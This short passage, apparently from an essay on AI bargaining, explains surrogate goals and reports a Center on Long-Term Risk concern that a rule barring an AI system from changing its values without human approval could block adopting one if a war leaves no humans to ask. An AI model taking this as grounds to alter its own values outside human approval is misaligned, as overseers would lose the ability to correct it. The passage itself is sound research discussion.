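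An earlier commitment can also rule out a later agreement. Surrogate goals, for instance, may work only if a player adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a sensible-looking safety rule could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. If developers forbid the system from changing its values without human approval, and a war then leaves no humans to ask, it can't adopt one even if that would make the conflict less harmful.
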